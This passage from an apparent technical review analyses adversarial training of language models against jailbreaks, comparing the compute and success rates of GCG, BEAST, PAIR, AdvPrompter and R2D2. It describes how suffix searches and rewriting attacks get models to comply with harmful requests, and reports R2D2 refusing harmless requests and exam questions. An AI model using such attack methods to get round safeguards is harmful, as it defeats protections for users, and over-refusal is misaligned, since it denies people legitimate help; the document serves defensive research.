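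The draft model may contribute very little. Under the formula Zhao and colleagues give for $\alpha$, two unrelated rankings score 0.5 on average. If their code uses this formula, the mean $\alpha$ of 0.45 implies that GPT-2 ranks the swaps no better than chance, and that probe sampling tests about 67 candidates chosen almost at random. Their comparison of draft models also suggests this. Flan-T5 had the highest average agreement (0.61) and the lowest ASR (57%), while a pruned version of Llama 2 had the lowest agreement (0.35) and the highest ASR (91%).

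Both groups tested their searches as attacks on finished models, and no published adversarial training run seems to use either one. Training also complicates probe sampling, because the target model keeps changing while the draft model stays the same. Lowering $B$ in plain GCG avoids this problem, and at least one group has trained that way.

### Shorter suffixes

*Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks* (Fu, Ding and colleagues, 2025) argues that training on suffixes whose length grows only as $\sqrt{M}$ is enough to defend against suffixes of length $M$. If an attacker quadruples the length of the suffix, the defender only needs to double the length used in training.

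#### What the theorem covers

The proof concerns a transformer with one attention layer and no nonlinearity, which is much simpler than a chat model. The transformer receives $N$ worked examples of a linear function, each an input of $d$ numbers with its correct output, and predicts the output for a new input. The attacker appends $M$ further examples and may shift each of their inputs by a limited distance. The number of appended examples is fixed at $M_{\text{train}}$ during training and is $M_{\text{test}}$ in the attack at test time.

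Fu and colleagues could not solve this training problem directly, so they replaced its loss with an upper bound and worked out the weights to which training on the bound converges. For those weights, they proved an upper limit on the error under attack that is the sum of three terms. The first is of order $d$, the second of order $d^2/N$, and the last of order

$$N^2\left(\frac{\sqrt{M_{\text{test}}}}{M_{\text{train}}}\right)^{4}.$$

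Only the last term depends on the suffix lengths. It stays constant if $M_{\text{train}}$ grows in proportion to $\sqrt{M_{\text{test}}}$, which gives the square-root rule. The result assumes that both lengths are at most of order $N$ and that the permitted shift is of order $\sqrt{d}$.

The theorem shows that the error bound need not grow as attacks lengthen, but the bound can still be large. When $M_{\text{train}}$ is proportional to $\sqrt{M_{\text{test}}}$, the last term is of order $N^2$. Keeping that term below a fixed number as $N$ grows would require $M_{\text{train}}$ to be of order $\sqrt{N M_{\text{test}}}$, which is no shorter than the attack itself because $M_{\text{test}}$ is at most of order $N$. The theorem therefore does not show that training on short attacks makes the error small, even in this simple system.

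#### Training five chat models

Fu and colleagues trained Vicuna 7B, Mistral 7B, Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B against GCG with suffixes of 5 to 50 tokens, then attacked them with suffixes of 5 to 120 tokens. Each run made 125 updates on batches of 64 prompts, made up of eight harmful requests with attack suffixes and 56 ordinary instructions. Before every update, GCG ran for 150 steps on each of the eight harmful requests, with 64 candidates per step. The updates changed only small matrices added to the attention layers (LoRA), not the original weights.

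The evaluation used 100 harmful requests and sampled ten replies to each attacked prompt. An attack counted as successful if any of the ten replies was harmful. Training with 20-token suffixes reduced GCG's attack success rate by at least 30% on all five models at every attack suffix length up to 120 tokens. The trained models gave somewhat worse answers to ordinary instructions, but still won close to half or more of their comparisons with Davinci003, an older OpenAI model.

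The runs took between 8.9 and 20.4 hours, depending on the model and the suffix length.

| Suffix length in training | 5 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B (hours) | 10.2 | 11.3 | 13.8 | 16.0 | 18.2 | 20.4 |
| Llama 3 8B (hours) | 9.7 | 10.8 | 13.1 | 15.3 | 17.7 | 20.2 |

Shortening the suffix from 50 tokens to 5 only halves the training time, because the model still has to process the target and formatting tokens for every candidate, and the weight updates and fixed overheads do not shrink. If the prompts resemble those behind the earlier estimate of 43, the target and formatting take about 23 tokens, so $L$ falls from 73 to 28, a factor of 2.6. Of the three quantities in the search budget, length has the most theory behind it, but cutting it saves the least. The same experiment also cuts the search to 150 steps with 64 candidates each, which reduces the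 number of candidate evaluations from the standard 256,000 to 9,600, a factor of 27.

#### Does the square root hold for real models?

For each model, Fu and colleagues computed the correlation between ASR and the ratio $\sqrt{M_{\text{test}}}/M_{\text{train}}$ over 48 combinations of training and attack lengths. For GCG attacks, the correlation was above 0.7 for all five models. This supports the direction of the claim but hardly tests the square root, because ASR could also correlate strongly with this ratio if it fell with training length and rose with attack length in some other way.

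Their results for the larger Vicuna 13B show the pattern in more detail.

| GCG suffix length in the attack | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 | 100 | 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 92% | 94% | 99% | 96% | 98% | 96% | 99% | 98% |
| Trained with length 5 | 11% | 19% | 30% | 53% | 55% | 67% | 70% | 68% |
| Trained with length 20 | 12% | 9% | 11% | 6% | 6% | 6% | 8% | 7% |

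The model trained on 5-token suffixes resisted attacks of that length but not longer ones. When the model was trained on 20-token suffixes, ASR did not rise with attack length. These results fit a square-root rule, but they fit equally well with a minimum useful training length, somewhere between 5 and 20 tokens, beyond which training on longer suffixes makes no difference. Distinguishing between these explanations would require attacks much longer than 120 tokens.

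The attacks with long suffixes might also have been stronger with a larger search budget. Every test attack ran for 500 steps, apparently with 64 candidates, regardless of suffix length. That allows an average of 25 replacements per position in a 20-token suffix but only about four in a 120-token suffix.

The rule is also less reliable for attacks not used in training. On Llama 3 8B, ASR did not correlate significantly with the ratio for any of the four other suffix attacks. For two of them, Fu and colleagues attribute this to ASR being near zero at almost every length, which is a good result for the defender. For the other two, BEAST and GCQ, they suggest that training on a single attack may not generalise well.

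Training on suffixes helped against PAIR, an attack in which a language model rephrases the request, but the extra compute for longer suffixes brought no clear benefit. PAIR's ASR on Vicuna 7B was 84% before training, 53% after training with 5-token suffixes, 42% with 20 tokens and 55% with 50. On Qwen2.5 it fell from 71% to between 17% and 26%, with no trend by suffix length.

The position of the adversarial tokens matters too. Howe and colleagues trained spam classifiers against ten-token suffixes, then tested them with the adversarial tokens elsewhere in the text. Larger models kept most of their robustness when the tokens appeared 90% of the way through, but no model reliably resisted them at the start. Training on prefixes instead of suffixes would raise $L$ considerably, because the model could no longer cache the request.

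## Reusing adversarial prompts across training steps

A five-step search produces a weak attack if it starts from scratch before every model update. A defender can instead store the adversarial prompts and continue each search where an earlier one stopped. Each update then needs only a few steps, while each prompt accumulates search steps over the training run. But the model keeps changing, so some of the earlier search may be wasted.

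### Carrying perturbations over in image training

The idea comes from the "free" adversarial training that Shafahi and colleagues developed for images. Because the weight update and the attack step share one backward pass, each update allows only one attack step. The method replays each batch $m$ times in a row, which strengthens the attack by adding one step to the perturbation each time. It also divides the number of passes through the data by $m$, so the total number of updates stays the same. The attack on each new batch starts from the perturbation left over from the previous batch, even though the images are different.

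The number of replays acts like the number of attack steps in ordinary adversarial training. These are the results on CIFAR-10, with a 20-step attack at test time:

| Training | Accuracy, clean images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Free, 2 replays | 91.45% | 33.92% |
| Free, 4 replays | 87.83% | 41.15% |
| Free, 8 replays | 85.96% | 46.82% |
| Free, 10 replays | 83.94% | 46.31% |
| Seven-step attack on every batch | 87.25% | 45.84% |

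Every perturbation in free training is slightly out of date, because the model's weights change between the perturbation's latest gradient step and the training step that uses it. This caused no visible harm with eight replays.

The saving does not apply to GCG, which uses less than 1% of its compute on gradients. For text, only starting from an earlier attack is useful.

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2019) set a closer precedent for a stored pool in *Efficient Adversarial Training with Transferable Adversarial Examples*. They kept a separate perturbation for every training image and improved it once per epoch. To test whether old perturbations still work, they took versions of a network from four successive epochs and attacked the last with perturbations made on each of the first three. They measured transfer in errors and in loss, on a scale where 1 means the attack works equally well on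 both networks. Perturbations from all three earlier versions scored above 0.93 on both measures. Perturbations made on networks trained separately, from other random seeds, transferred less well.

They also measured how much attack strength accumulates across epochs. On MNIST, one attack step per epoch over 40 epochs reached the same loss as a fresh 35-step attack. On CIFAR-10, one step per epoch over ten epochs matched a fresh 12-step attack. A step taken against older weights thus raised the loss roughly as much as one against the current weights. Reusing attacks across epochs cut training on CIFAR-10 from 33 hours to about two, with comparable robustness.

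Image training usually crops and shifts the pictures at random, so a stored perturbation no longer lines up with its image. Zheng and colleagues had to reverse each transformation before storing the perturbation. They also discarded all stored perturbations at regular intervals and started again, because the weights change so drastically early in training that the first perturbations are useless later on.

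### The R2D2 loop

Mazeika and colleagues credit free adversarial training for the idea behind R2D2, short for Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense, although its pool works more like the stored perturbations of Zheng's group. The pool has $N=180$ entries. Each consists of an adversarial prompt and a fixed target string for GCG. One pass through the loop goes as follows:

1. Sample $n=8$ entries at random from the pool.
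2. Run $m=5$ GCG steps on each of the eight prompts, against the model's current weights, and store the improved prompts in the pool.
3. Compute two losses on the improved prompts and a third on ordinary conversations.
4. Update the weights to lower the sum of the three losses.
5. After every $L=50$ updates, reset $K=20\%$ of the pool, chosen at random.

The training objective has three losses, two of them on adversarial prompts. The "toward" loss raises the probability of a refusal, which in R2D2 is always the same sentence. The "away" loss lowers the probability of the target string after the search has raised it. The third loss is the standard fine-tuning loss on UltraChat, a collection of ordinary conversations.

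The reset resembles the one in image training, but Mazeika and colleagues give a different reason for it. They want more diverse prompts, and GCG tends to keep refining the ones it already has. Resetting also removes prompts whose early search steps were fitted to an earlier version of the model. However, a reset prompt starts again as a weak attack.

### How much search each prompt receives

The published run made 500 updates, starting from the base version of Mistral 7B, which had no chat training. The number of GCG steps per pool entry was

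$$\frac{500\times 8\times 5}{180}\approx 111,$$

compared with 500 for one standard search. The whole run took 20,000 steps, a hundredth of what a standard search on every prompt before every update would have needed.

Because of the resets, most prompts received fewer than 111 steps. Each reset restarts 36 entries. The tenth reset comes after the last update and has no effect, but the first nine added 324 prompts to the original 180, for a total of 504. Each prompt therefore received about 40 steps on average. Only about 24 of the original 180 prompts should have survived all nine resets. At the end of the run, the prompts in the pool had received about 50 steps on average, a tenth of a standard search.

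A given entry is sampled once every 22.5 updates on average. Because sampling is random, the gaps vary, and an entry has about a one in ten chance of going unsampled for 50 updates in a row. When it is sampled, five GCG steps have to adapt it to all the changes in the model since it was last sampled. The loop as a whole runs GCG before every model update, so when Xhonneux and colleagues describe R2D2 as updating its attack only after every $k$ training steps, the description is fair only for a single pool entry.

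These calculations all assume that the released model was trained with the settings in the HarmBench paper, which is somewhat uncertain.

### What the training achieved

GCG succeeded on 5.9% of harmful requests against the R2D2 model, compared with 31.8% against Llama 2 7B Chat and 30.2% against Llama 2 13B Chat, which had been the most robust models against this attack. The test searches ran much longer than the searches that produced the training prompts, and extra steps did not bring GCG's loss down to a low value. Training on partly optimised suffixes was thus enough to make the model resist fully optimised ones.

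Zephyr 7B is a better comparison for the R2D2 model than Llama 2, which had different pretraining and different training afterward. Zephyr and R2D2 start from the same Mistral base model and use the same conversation data, although Zephyr also had a preference-learning stage. HarmBench tested all three models with the same attacks. The success rates below are for its test set, where the GCG figures differ from the headline ones by a few tenths of a point.

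| Attack | Llama 2 7B Chat | Zephyr 7B | R2D2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 31.9% | 69.4% | 6.3% |
| GCG suffixes made on other models | 19.3% | 60.9% | 0.0% |
| AutoPrompt (an older suffix search) | 16.6% | 59.7% | 5.0% |
| AutoDAN (evolves human-written jailbreaks) | 0.0% | 75.6% | 17.2% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | 0.7% | 66.5% | 13.7% |
| Stochastic few-shot (a model writes prompts from examples) | 5.0% | 63.7% | 43.1% |
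| PAIR (a model rephrases the request) | 9.4% | 59.1% | 47.8% |
| TAP (a branching version of PAIR) | 9.1% | 67.8% | 61.9% |
| None, plain request | 0.6% | 67.8% | 15.0% |

R2D2 lowered the success rate of every attack relative to Zephyr, but by very uneven amounts. Suffix searches almost stopped working, while TAP's success rate fell by six percentage points. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that general robustness may require training against several different kinds of attack. An attacker can also choose the method that works best, and by that measure the R2D2 model is less robust than Llama 2 7B Chat, which reverses the headline comparison. The best attack in the table succeeds 61.9% of the time against the R2D2 model and 31.9% of the time against Llama 2 7B Chat.

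The last row of the table covers harmful requests that carried no attack. Zephyr complied with about two-thirds of them because its developers had not trained it to refuse, while R2D2 complied with 15%. Much of R2D2's advantage over Zephyr may therefore come from learning to refuse at all, which ordinary refusal training could have taught with far less compute.

That 15% is also odd because it is higher than GCG's success rate. Adding an optimised suffix made the R2D2 model *less* likely to comply. The effect is clearest for requests that come with a passage of background text. The model complied with 50.6% of them without an attack, 23.5% under GCG and none when the suffix came from other models. The most likely explanation is that the model learned to refuse prompts that contain strings of strange tokens. An attacker would then do better to leave the suffix off, and the low GCG figure overstates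 how well the model resists harmful requests in general.

#### Refusing harmless requests

The R2D2 model scored 6.0 on MT-Bench, a test of conversational ability, compared with 6.5 for the instruction-tuned version of Mistral 7B. Mazeika and colleagues took this as a sign that the model had gained robustness with little loss of general ability.

Xhonneux and colleagues later found a larger side effect. They wrote 40 harmless requests with the same grammar as HarmBench's harmful ones, such as "Tell me a story". Zephyr answered all 40, and the R2D2 model answered 17. The R2D2 model answered many of the same requests when they began with "Could you please". It was also more likely to answer harmful requests when they were phrased politely, which suggests that it had partly learned to refuse commands rather than harmful content.

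Standard benchmarks had not revealed this. MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, is usually run without the chat template, the formatting that marks a user's turn in a conversation. Under those conditions, the R2D2 model scored 61.7%, slightly above Zephyr's 60.3%. When the template was included, R2D2 refused 308 of 5,700 questions, while Zephyr refused none.

The pool may have contributed to the problem. GCG rewrites the adversarial part of a prompt but leaves the harmful request unchanged, so the model sees the same style of request throughout the 500 updates, always with the same refusal sentence as the right answer. But reuse is probably not the whole explanation, because a Zephyr model that Xhonneux and colleagues trained with their own method, which has no pool of text prompts, refused 217 of the same MMLU questions, although it answered nearly all of the 40 harmless requests.

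### What the run cost

The two published accounts of R2D2's compute differ by a factor of 16. Mazeika and colleagues report 500 updates, with eight prompts attacked in each. Xhonneux and colleagues estimate that training took 165,632,000 forward and backward passes in total, assuming 2,000 updates on batches of 32 adversarial prompts and 224 ordinary examples.

Their total is easy to reconstruct. Five GCG steps take 5 × 513 forward passes and five backward passes, or 2,570 passes per attacked prompt. In the weight update, each adversarial prompt counts twice, once for the away loss and once for the toward loss, which makes 224 + 64 = 288 examples with a forward and a backward pass each:

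$$2{,}000\times(32\times 2{,}570+2\times 288)=165{,}632{,}000.$$

The formula gives 500 × (8 × 2,570 + 2 × 72) = 10,352,000 with the HarmBench paper's settings and the same seven-to-one mix of ordinary and adversarial examples. The difference comes from four times as many updates and four times as many prompts per update.

Xhonneux and colleagues cite the released code's documentation as their source for the batch size but give none for the 2,000 updates. Mazeika and colleagues released the training code on 26 February 2024, almost three weeks after HarmBench first appeared, and its default settings may differ from those they used for the published model.

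Running times offer an independent check. The published run took 16 hours on eight A100s, or 128 A100-hours, which can be compared with two speeds. The HarmBench figure is 2.4 seconds per GCG step. Xhonneux and colleagues timed one complete R2D2 update at 1,567.8 seconds on a single A100. If that update attacked 32 prompts for five steps each, it took 9.8 seconds per GCG step, including the weight update. The table applies both speeds to three possible configurations. The middle one is a reconstruction that neither group reports, combining the paper's number of updates with the batch size from the code.

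| Configuration | GCG steps | Passes | A100-hours at 2.4 s per step | A100-hours at 9.8 s per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 updates, 8 prompts | 20,000 | 10.4 million | 13 | 54 |
| 500 updates, 32 prompts | 80,000 | 41.4 million | 53 | 218 |
| 2,000 updates, 32 prompts | 320,000 | 165.6 million | 213 | 871 |

The largest configuration would exceed the reported 128 A100-hours at either speed. To finish in that time, each GCG step would have had to take at most 1.44 seconds, even if the weight updates took no time. Geisler and colleagues needed 1.3 seconds per step on a newer, faster GPU. The smallest configuration fits within the reported time, but leaves more than half of it for weight updates and overheads. That is possible, since R2D2 keeps the full training state of a seven-billion-parameter model in memory alongside the attack. The middle configuration fits best, because the reported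 time lies between its two estimates.

The best single figure for R2D2's compute is therefore the 128 A100-hours its developers reported. Training the published model probably took between 10 and 41 million passes, so the count of 165.6 million is likely too high by a factor of at least four. Any comparison that uses the higher count overstates R2D2's compute relative to other methods by the same factor.

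Attacking 32 prompts per update would also have changed the experiment's evidence about short searches. Each pool entry would have received 444 GCG steps over the run instead of 111, and the average prompt at the end would have been optimized for about 200 steps instead of 50. The result would still show that five steps per update are enough when the prompts persist, but it would be weaker evidence that a defender can train on suffixes optimized for only a tenth of the usual number of steps.

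### Stale prompts

A stored prompt is stale when it worked against earlier weights but no longer works against the current ones. Training on it wastes most of the update because the model already refuses, so both adversarial losses are close to zero and the weights barely move. In R2D2, the eight prompts the model has just trained on should go stale fastest, because the away loss directly undoes what the search achieved on them.

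Mazeika and colleagues do not report how much strength stored prompts lose between uses, so the rate for text is uncertain. The image results are encouraging, but there is reason to expect text to behave worse. An image attack can only make changes too small to notice, so an old perturbation is never far from the best one available. Suffixes have no such limit, so the best suffix for the new weights may share no tokens with the old one, and GCG can replace only one token per step.

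HarmBench provides one indirect measurement of how well very stale prompts work. Its transfer attack optimises suffixes on four Llama 2 and Vicuna models and then tries them on others. These suffixes worked on Zephyr 60.9% of the time and never worked on the R2D2 model, while a fresh GCG search against R2D2 still succeeded 6.3% of the time. Because the suffixes were not optimised on an earlier version of R2D2, they may be less effective against it than old suffixes from its own pool would be. Still, a defender who kept training on such a fixed set would eventually see the model refuse every prompt in it and gain nothing more from it, even though a new search could still find successful attacks.

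The benefit of continuing an old search depends on how much of it survives. Suppose that a prompt has had $s$ steps of search and that a fraction $\rho$ of their value remains when the prompt next comes up. After $m$ more steps, the prompt is about as strong as one from a fresh search of $\rho s+m$ steps. If nothing survives, R2D2 is no better than a five-step search from scratch. If the same fraction survives each time, a prompt that the loop never resets levels off at

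$$s^*=\frac{m}{1-\rho}.$$

With $m=5$, keeping 90% between uses gives prompts worth 50 fresh steps, while keeping 50% gives only ten. This model is simplified, since search steps do not all add the same amount, but it explains why more updates cannot fully make up for a short search. Once a pool has levelled off, further training improves its prompts only as fast as they decay.

### How often to refresh

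Designs differ in how often they replace or improve the prompts. The extremes are R2D2, which does some new search before every update, and static pools, such as the human-written prompts that Jain and colleagues used. A language model can also generate a static pool. *AdvPrompter* (2024) trains one to write adversarial suffixes, uses it to generate a synthetic dataset, and fine-tunes the target model on that dataset. This made the target more robust and left its MMLU scores high. Xhonneux and colleagues class such methods as data augmentation, because the attack does not adapt to the model during training.

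MART, by Ge and colleagues, falls in between. Its attacking model writes new prompts against the current version of the target in each of four rounds, whereas R2D2 runs 500 rounds of search. The training uses ordinary fine-tuning and rejection sampling, which generates several replies and keeps only those that score well.

MART also differs from R2D2 in that it keeps the weights of the attacking model, while R2D2 stores finished prompts, which lose value whenever the target changes. If the attacking model has learned a general way of wording requests that gets past the target, it can write new prompts that way even after the old ones have stopped working. This may be why four refreshes were enough to produce a large effect, although the published results do not isolate the cause.

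The 84.7% fall in unsafe replies was measured with a reward model, a language model trained to score replies. Human reviewers found a fall of 53.7%. Neither figure is comparable with R2D2's success rates, because the test prompts, the target models and the definition of an unsafe reply all differ. Ge and colleagues report no loss of helpfulness.

They left attacks that unfold over a whole conversation to future work. *MTSA* (2025) addresses these attacks, also by red-teaming in rounds, and uses MART as a baseline. Its attacks target a fixed list of 2,073 harmful requests, selected from 3,740 in five existing collections. Refreshing the attacks does not broaden this list, and R2D2 has the same limitation because its targets are also fixed.

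| Method | When the prompts change | What carries over |
|---|---|---|
| R2D2 | before every update, 8 of 180 prompts | the prompts |
| MART | four times in the whole run | the attacking model |
| *AdvPrompter* | never during the target's training | the prompts |
| Jain and colleagues | never | the prompts |

Refreshing prompts in rounds has practical advantages that pass counts do not measure. The defender can produce all the prompts for a round in one large batch, which suits methods that generate text, and does not need memory for the attack while updating the weights. The search can also run on separate machines, whereas R2D2 has to alternate between attack and training on the same GPUs 500 times. The disadvantage is that all the prompts in a round target the weights from the start of that round, so they are most out of date for the last updates before a refresh. Shorter rounds reduce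 this problem but require more frequent switching between attack and training.

The 20,000 GCG steps in R2D2's published settings are enough for 40 standard searches of 500 steps each. For the same compute, a defender could have either 40 fully optimised prompts that never change or 180 weaker ones that are updated as the model changes. With only 40 static prompts, the model might memorise the suffixes and learn little about suffixes in general. A mixed design would run a standard search on all 180 prompts before training and then refine them as R2D2 does. That would take 110,000 steps, five and a half times R2D2's budget, and the reset rule, unless changed, would discard most of the prepared prompts by the end of training.

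Training without a pool is also computationally feasible. Fu and colleagues used no pool in their experiments on suffix length, and their shortened searches totaled 9.6 million candidate evaluations per training run. R2D2's published settings total 10.2 million, spread over four times as many updates. Both groups obtained large drops in GCG's success rate, but they trained different models and scored success differently, so their results don't show which use of compute is better. MixAT later came closest to a controlled comparison of static and refreshed prompts.

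A defender can check a pool for staleness with very little compute instead of guessing the right interval between searches. One forward pass per prompt measures how probable the target string still is. Checking 180 prompts takes about a third of the compute of a single GCG step, and R2D2 runs 40 such steps before each update. Even with full-length inputs and no prefix caching, the check would add only about 5% to the FLOPs of the search. The training loop could then run GCG on the prompts that have weakened most, instead of sampling eight at random as R2D2 does, or it could delay the search while most of the pool still works.

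## Cheaper generators of adversarial text

A stored pool reduces the number of GCG steps a defender needs, but each step still tests hundreds of candidates. Several other attacks produce adversarial text with far less computation. Beam search builds a suffix one token at a time, a second language model can reword the request, and a model trained as an attacker can write a new prompt in a second or two. These generators may find different attacks from GCG, or fewer of them, and a model trained on those attacks may not resist others.

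### Beam search

Sadasivan, Saha and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Adversarial Attacks on Language Models In One GPU Minute*, introduced BEAST, a suffix search that uses only forward passes. It takes the same inputs as GCG, a harmful request and the opening of a compliant reply, and works as follows for a beam of width $k$:

1. The target model reads the request and predicts the next token. BEAST samples $k$ tokens from this prediction, and each one starts a partial suffix.
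2. For each partial suffix, the model predicts the next token again and BEAST samples $k$ continuations, which gives $k^2$ candidates.
3. A forward pass on each candidate measures how probable it makes the compliant opening.
4. BEAST keeps the $k$ best candidates and returns to step 2, until the suffix has 40 tokens.

With $k=15$, each round of BEAST scores 225 candidates. The whole search takes 8,775 passes to score candidates and about 600 to predict next tokens, for a total roughly 1/27 that of a standard GCG search. Sadasivan and colleagues report that BEAST is 25 to 65 times faster than gradient-based attacks and attribute the speedup to avoiding gradients. But computing gradients takes less than 1% of GCG's compute, so most of the saving must come from testing fewer candidates.

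The beam width, $k$, determines how much compute BEAST uses. On an A6000, a workstation GPU, BEAST jailbroke Vicuna 7B on 66% of requests in ten seconds each with $k=3$, and on 98% in 2.65 minutes each with $k=15$. With a limit of one minute per prompt it reached 89%, while a gradient-based search for readable suffixes needed over an hour to reach 70%. The scoring was lenient, since an attack counted as a success if any of five replies lacked a stock refusal phrase, but human reviewers of 50 attacks largely agreed with it.

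At one minute per prompt, attacking the 4,000 prompts of an R2D2-sized run would take 67 GPU-hours, compared with 1,333 for full GCG searches. But Vicuna is an easy target. Against Llama 2 7B Chat, BEAST succeeded on 9% of requests in one minute and 12% in two. A defender's attacks would also succeed less often as training made the model more robust.

BEAST's design partly explains why extra time helps it so little. It never changes a token after adding it, whereas GCG can return to any position and replace the token there. A longer BEAST search therefore has to widen the beam or lengthen the suffix. For the same reason, BEAST cannot improve a stored suffix of fixed length after the model changes, so it does not suit a persistent pool well. Beam search is better suited to training an attacking model, which is how *AdvPrompter* uses it.

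### Rewriting the request

A rewriting attack uses a language model to rephrase a harmful request in ordinary language. The simplest kind, such as PAP (persuasive adversarial prompts), rewrites the request once, using a persuasion technique like an appeal to authority. PAIR rewrites repeatedly. At each step, its attacking model receives the previous prompt, the target's reply and a judge's verdict, then writes a new prompt. TAP extends this to a tree search. It tries several rewrites at each step, discards those that have drifted from the original request, and continues from the most promising ones.

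| Attack | Attacking model | Target model | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAP, one rewrite | one call | none, or one reply to test it | none, or one call |
| PAIR, each step | one call | one reply | one call |
| TAP, each step | one call per branch | one reply per surviving branch | a relevance check per branch and a score per reply |

A single rewrite takes very little compute. By the $2NL$ rule, a model of eight billion parameters needs about $3.8\times10^{12}$ FLOPs to write 256 tokens, so one GCG step uses as much compute as 87 rewrites, and a 500-step search uses as much as 43,000 or more. Processing the instructions adds to the compute per rewrite, but a defender can cache them. Rewriting uses less compute because it doesn't run the target model, so the defender has to sample a reply and judge it to find out whether a rewrite works on the current model.

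*Risk Under Pressure* writes the compute for one PAIR step as

$$C_{\text{PAIR}} = 2N_{\text{target}}L_{\text{reply}} + 2N_{\text{judge}}L_{\text{judge}} + 2N_{\text{attacker}}L_{\text{attacker}}.$$

Replies in the paper's experiments averaged 180 to 320 tokens, and the judge's input averaged 1,800 to 2,200. With an eight-billion-parameter model in both roles, judging a reply would take about eight times as much compute as writing it. The paper's compute totals don't quite fit these lengths. Template attacks on the half-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 needed 8.2 trillion FLOPs on average to reach a 50% success rate, a quarter of what one judge call of that length should take. The judge's share of the compute is therefore uncertain, but too large to leave out.

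The attacking model can use even more compute. Beyer and colleagues put a PAIR step at $9.7\times10^{13}$ FLOPs, with the 13-billion-parameter Vicuna as the attacker and Llama 3.1 8B as the target. If nearly all of that goes to Vicuna, it processes about 3,700 tokens per step. A rewritten prompt is much shorter, so most of the compute probably goes to reprocessing the instructions and the conversation so far. With a smaller attacker or better caching, PAIR would need much less compute without any change to the method.

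A natural-language attack can also take more compute than GCG. AutoDAN, the attack that evolves human-written jailbreaks, takes $1.6\times10^{15}$ FLOPs per step in the same accounting, nearly five times as many as GCG, because it has a language model paraphrase many prompts and then tests each one.

### Cost per step and cost per success

A step adds a token in BEAST, replaces one in GCG, and rewrites the whole prompt in PAIR. The table combines Beyer and colleagues' FLOP estimates for Llama 3.1 8B with the number of steps they ran and the share of requests for which a single reply to the finished prompt was harmful. The last column is the compute for a full run divided by that share.

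| Attack | FLOPs per step | Steps | FLOPs per run | ASR, one reply | FLOPs per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | $3.3\times10^{14}$ | 250 | $8.3\times10^{16}$ | 32% | $2.6\times10^{17}$ |
| BEAST | $2.2\times10^{14}$ | 40 | $8.8\times10^{15}$ | 21% | $4.2\times10^{16}$ |
| PAIR | $9.7\times10^{13}$ | 20 | $1.9\times10^{15}$ | 12% | $1.6\times10^{16}$ |
| None, one sampled answer | $3.8\times10^{12}$ | 1 | $3.8\times10^{12}$ | 12% | $3.2\times10^{13}$ |

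BEAST uses two-thirds as much compute as GCG per step and a sixth as much per successful attack. For PAIR, the figures are about a third and a sixteenth. Both attacks save more per success than per step because they run far fewer steps than GCG, although more of their runs fail, which offsets some of the savings.

BEAST's step could use even less compute. It tests fewer than half as many candidates as GCG but needs two-thirds as many FLOPs, which implies that it processes about 65 tokens per candidate, compared with GCG's 43. Candidates that share a partial suffix differ only in their last token, so an implementation could cache everything before that token. If the compliant opening and formatting take about 23 tokens, as in the earlier estimate, it would then process only 24 tokens per candidate, and the compute per step would fall by more than half.

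In the last row of the table, Llama 3.1 8B complied with 12% of plain requests on a single try, the same rate as for prompts that PAIR had rewritten over 20 steps. Sampling ten answers to each plain request raised the rate to 31%. Beyer and colleagues compared the prompts from each step of every attack and found that only GCG consistently improved its prompts. PAIR did so to a lesser extent, and BEAST did so only on Llama 3.1. Much of what looks like search in the attacks that use less compute is therefore repeated sampling.

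Repeated sampling works well for attackers, who need only one harmful reply, however they get it. It is much less useful for adversarial training, which needs prompts that expose a weakness. Sampling 100 answers to a plain request still gives the defender only one prompt, and ordinary refusal training already covers it.

The ranking also changes with the target. The experiment included a Llama 2 7B with extra training to return to refusing even after it has begun to comply. Against this model, with 50 sampled replies per prompt, GCG succeeded on 37% of requests, PAIR on 12% and BEAST on 4%. If the attacks' compute per step keeps the same proportions as on Llama 3.1, BEAST loses its advantage over GCG, because both need about the same compute per success. PAIR still needs only about a twelfth as much.

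All these rates depend on an automatic judge. When human reviewers checked a sample of single replies that the judge had marked harmful, they agreed on only 59%. Correcting for this lowers GCG's rate on Llama 3.1 to 25%, BEAST's to 17% and PAIR's to 9%, but leaves their order unchanged. The judge's errors matter more in a training loop that uses its labels to select prompts, because the model would learn to refuse many prompts that had not produced anything harmful.

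### Training a model to write the attacks

A search starts afresh on each request, whereas a learned attacker stores what worked on earlier requests in its weights. *AdvPrompter* fine-tunes the base version of Llama 2 7B to continue a harmful request with a readable suffix that makes a given target model comply.

Training alternates between search and imitation. In the search phase, the attacking model proposes 48 possible next tokens for each of four partial suffixes. The target model scores each candidate by how probable it makes the opening of a compliant response, with a penalty for text to which a second language model assigns low probability. The search randomly selects four candidates, favoring those with better scores, and repeats the process until the suffix has 30 tokens. In the imitation phase, the attacking model trains on the best suffixes found so far, which improves its proposals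 for the next search.

Each search scores about 5,600 candidates, so ten passes over the 312 training requests score roughly 17.5 million. R2D2's published settings test 10.2 million candidates in the entire adversarial training run. Training the attacker still took less compute, at 32.4 A100-hours (16 hours and 12 minutes on two A100s) compared with 128 A100-hours for R2D2, because R2D2 also had to update all the weights of its defended model.

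After training, the attacker generates a suffix in one to two seconds, while a fresh search with GCG or AutoDAN takes 21 to 23 minutes. The paper's headline figure of an 800-fold speedup comes from this comparison and excludes the time needed to train the attacker.

#### The break-even point

Let $C_{\text{train}}$ be the one-off cost of training the attacker, $c_{\text{search}}$ the cost of finding one prompt by search, and $c_{\text{gen}}$ the cost of generating one with the trained attacker. For $n$ prompts, the learned attacker costs $C_{\text{train}}+n\,c_{\text{gen}}$ and the search costs $n\,c_{\text{search}}$. The two are equal at

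$$n^* = \frac{C_{\text{train}}}{c_{\text{search}}-c_{\text{gen}}}.$$

The answer depends heavily on which search the attacker replaces. The table uses 32.4 GPU-hours for training and two seconds per generated prompt. Its results are approximate because it treats the different GPUs as equal.

| Search the attacker replaces | GPU time per prompt | Break-even |
|---|---|---|
| Full search with GCG or AutoDAN | 21–23 min | 85–95 prompts |
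| BEAST with a one-minute limit | 1 min | about 2,000 prompts |
| Five GCG steps, as in R2D2 | 12 s | about 11,700 prompts |

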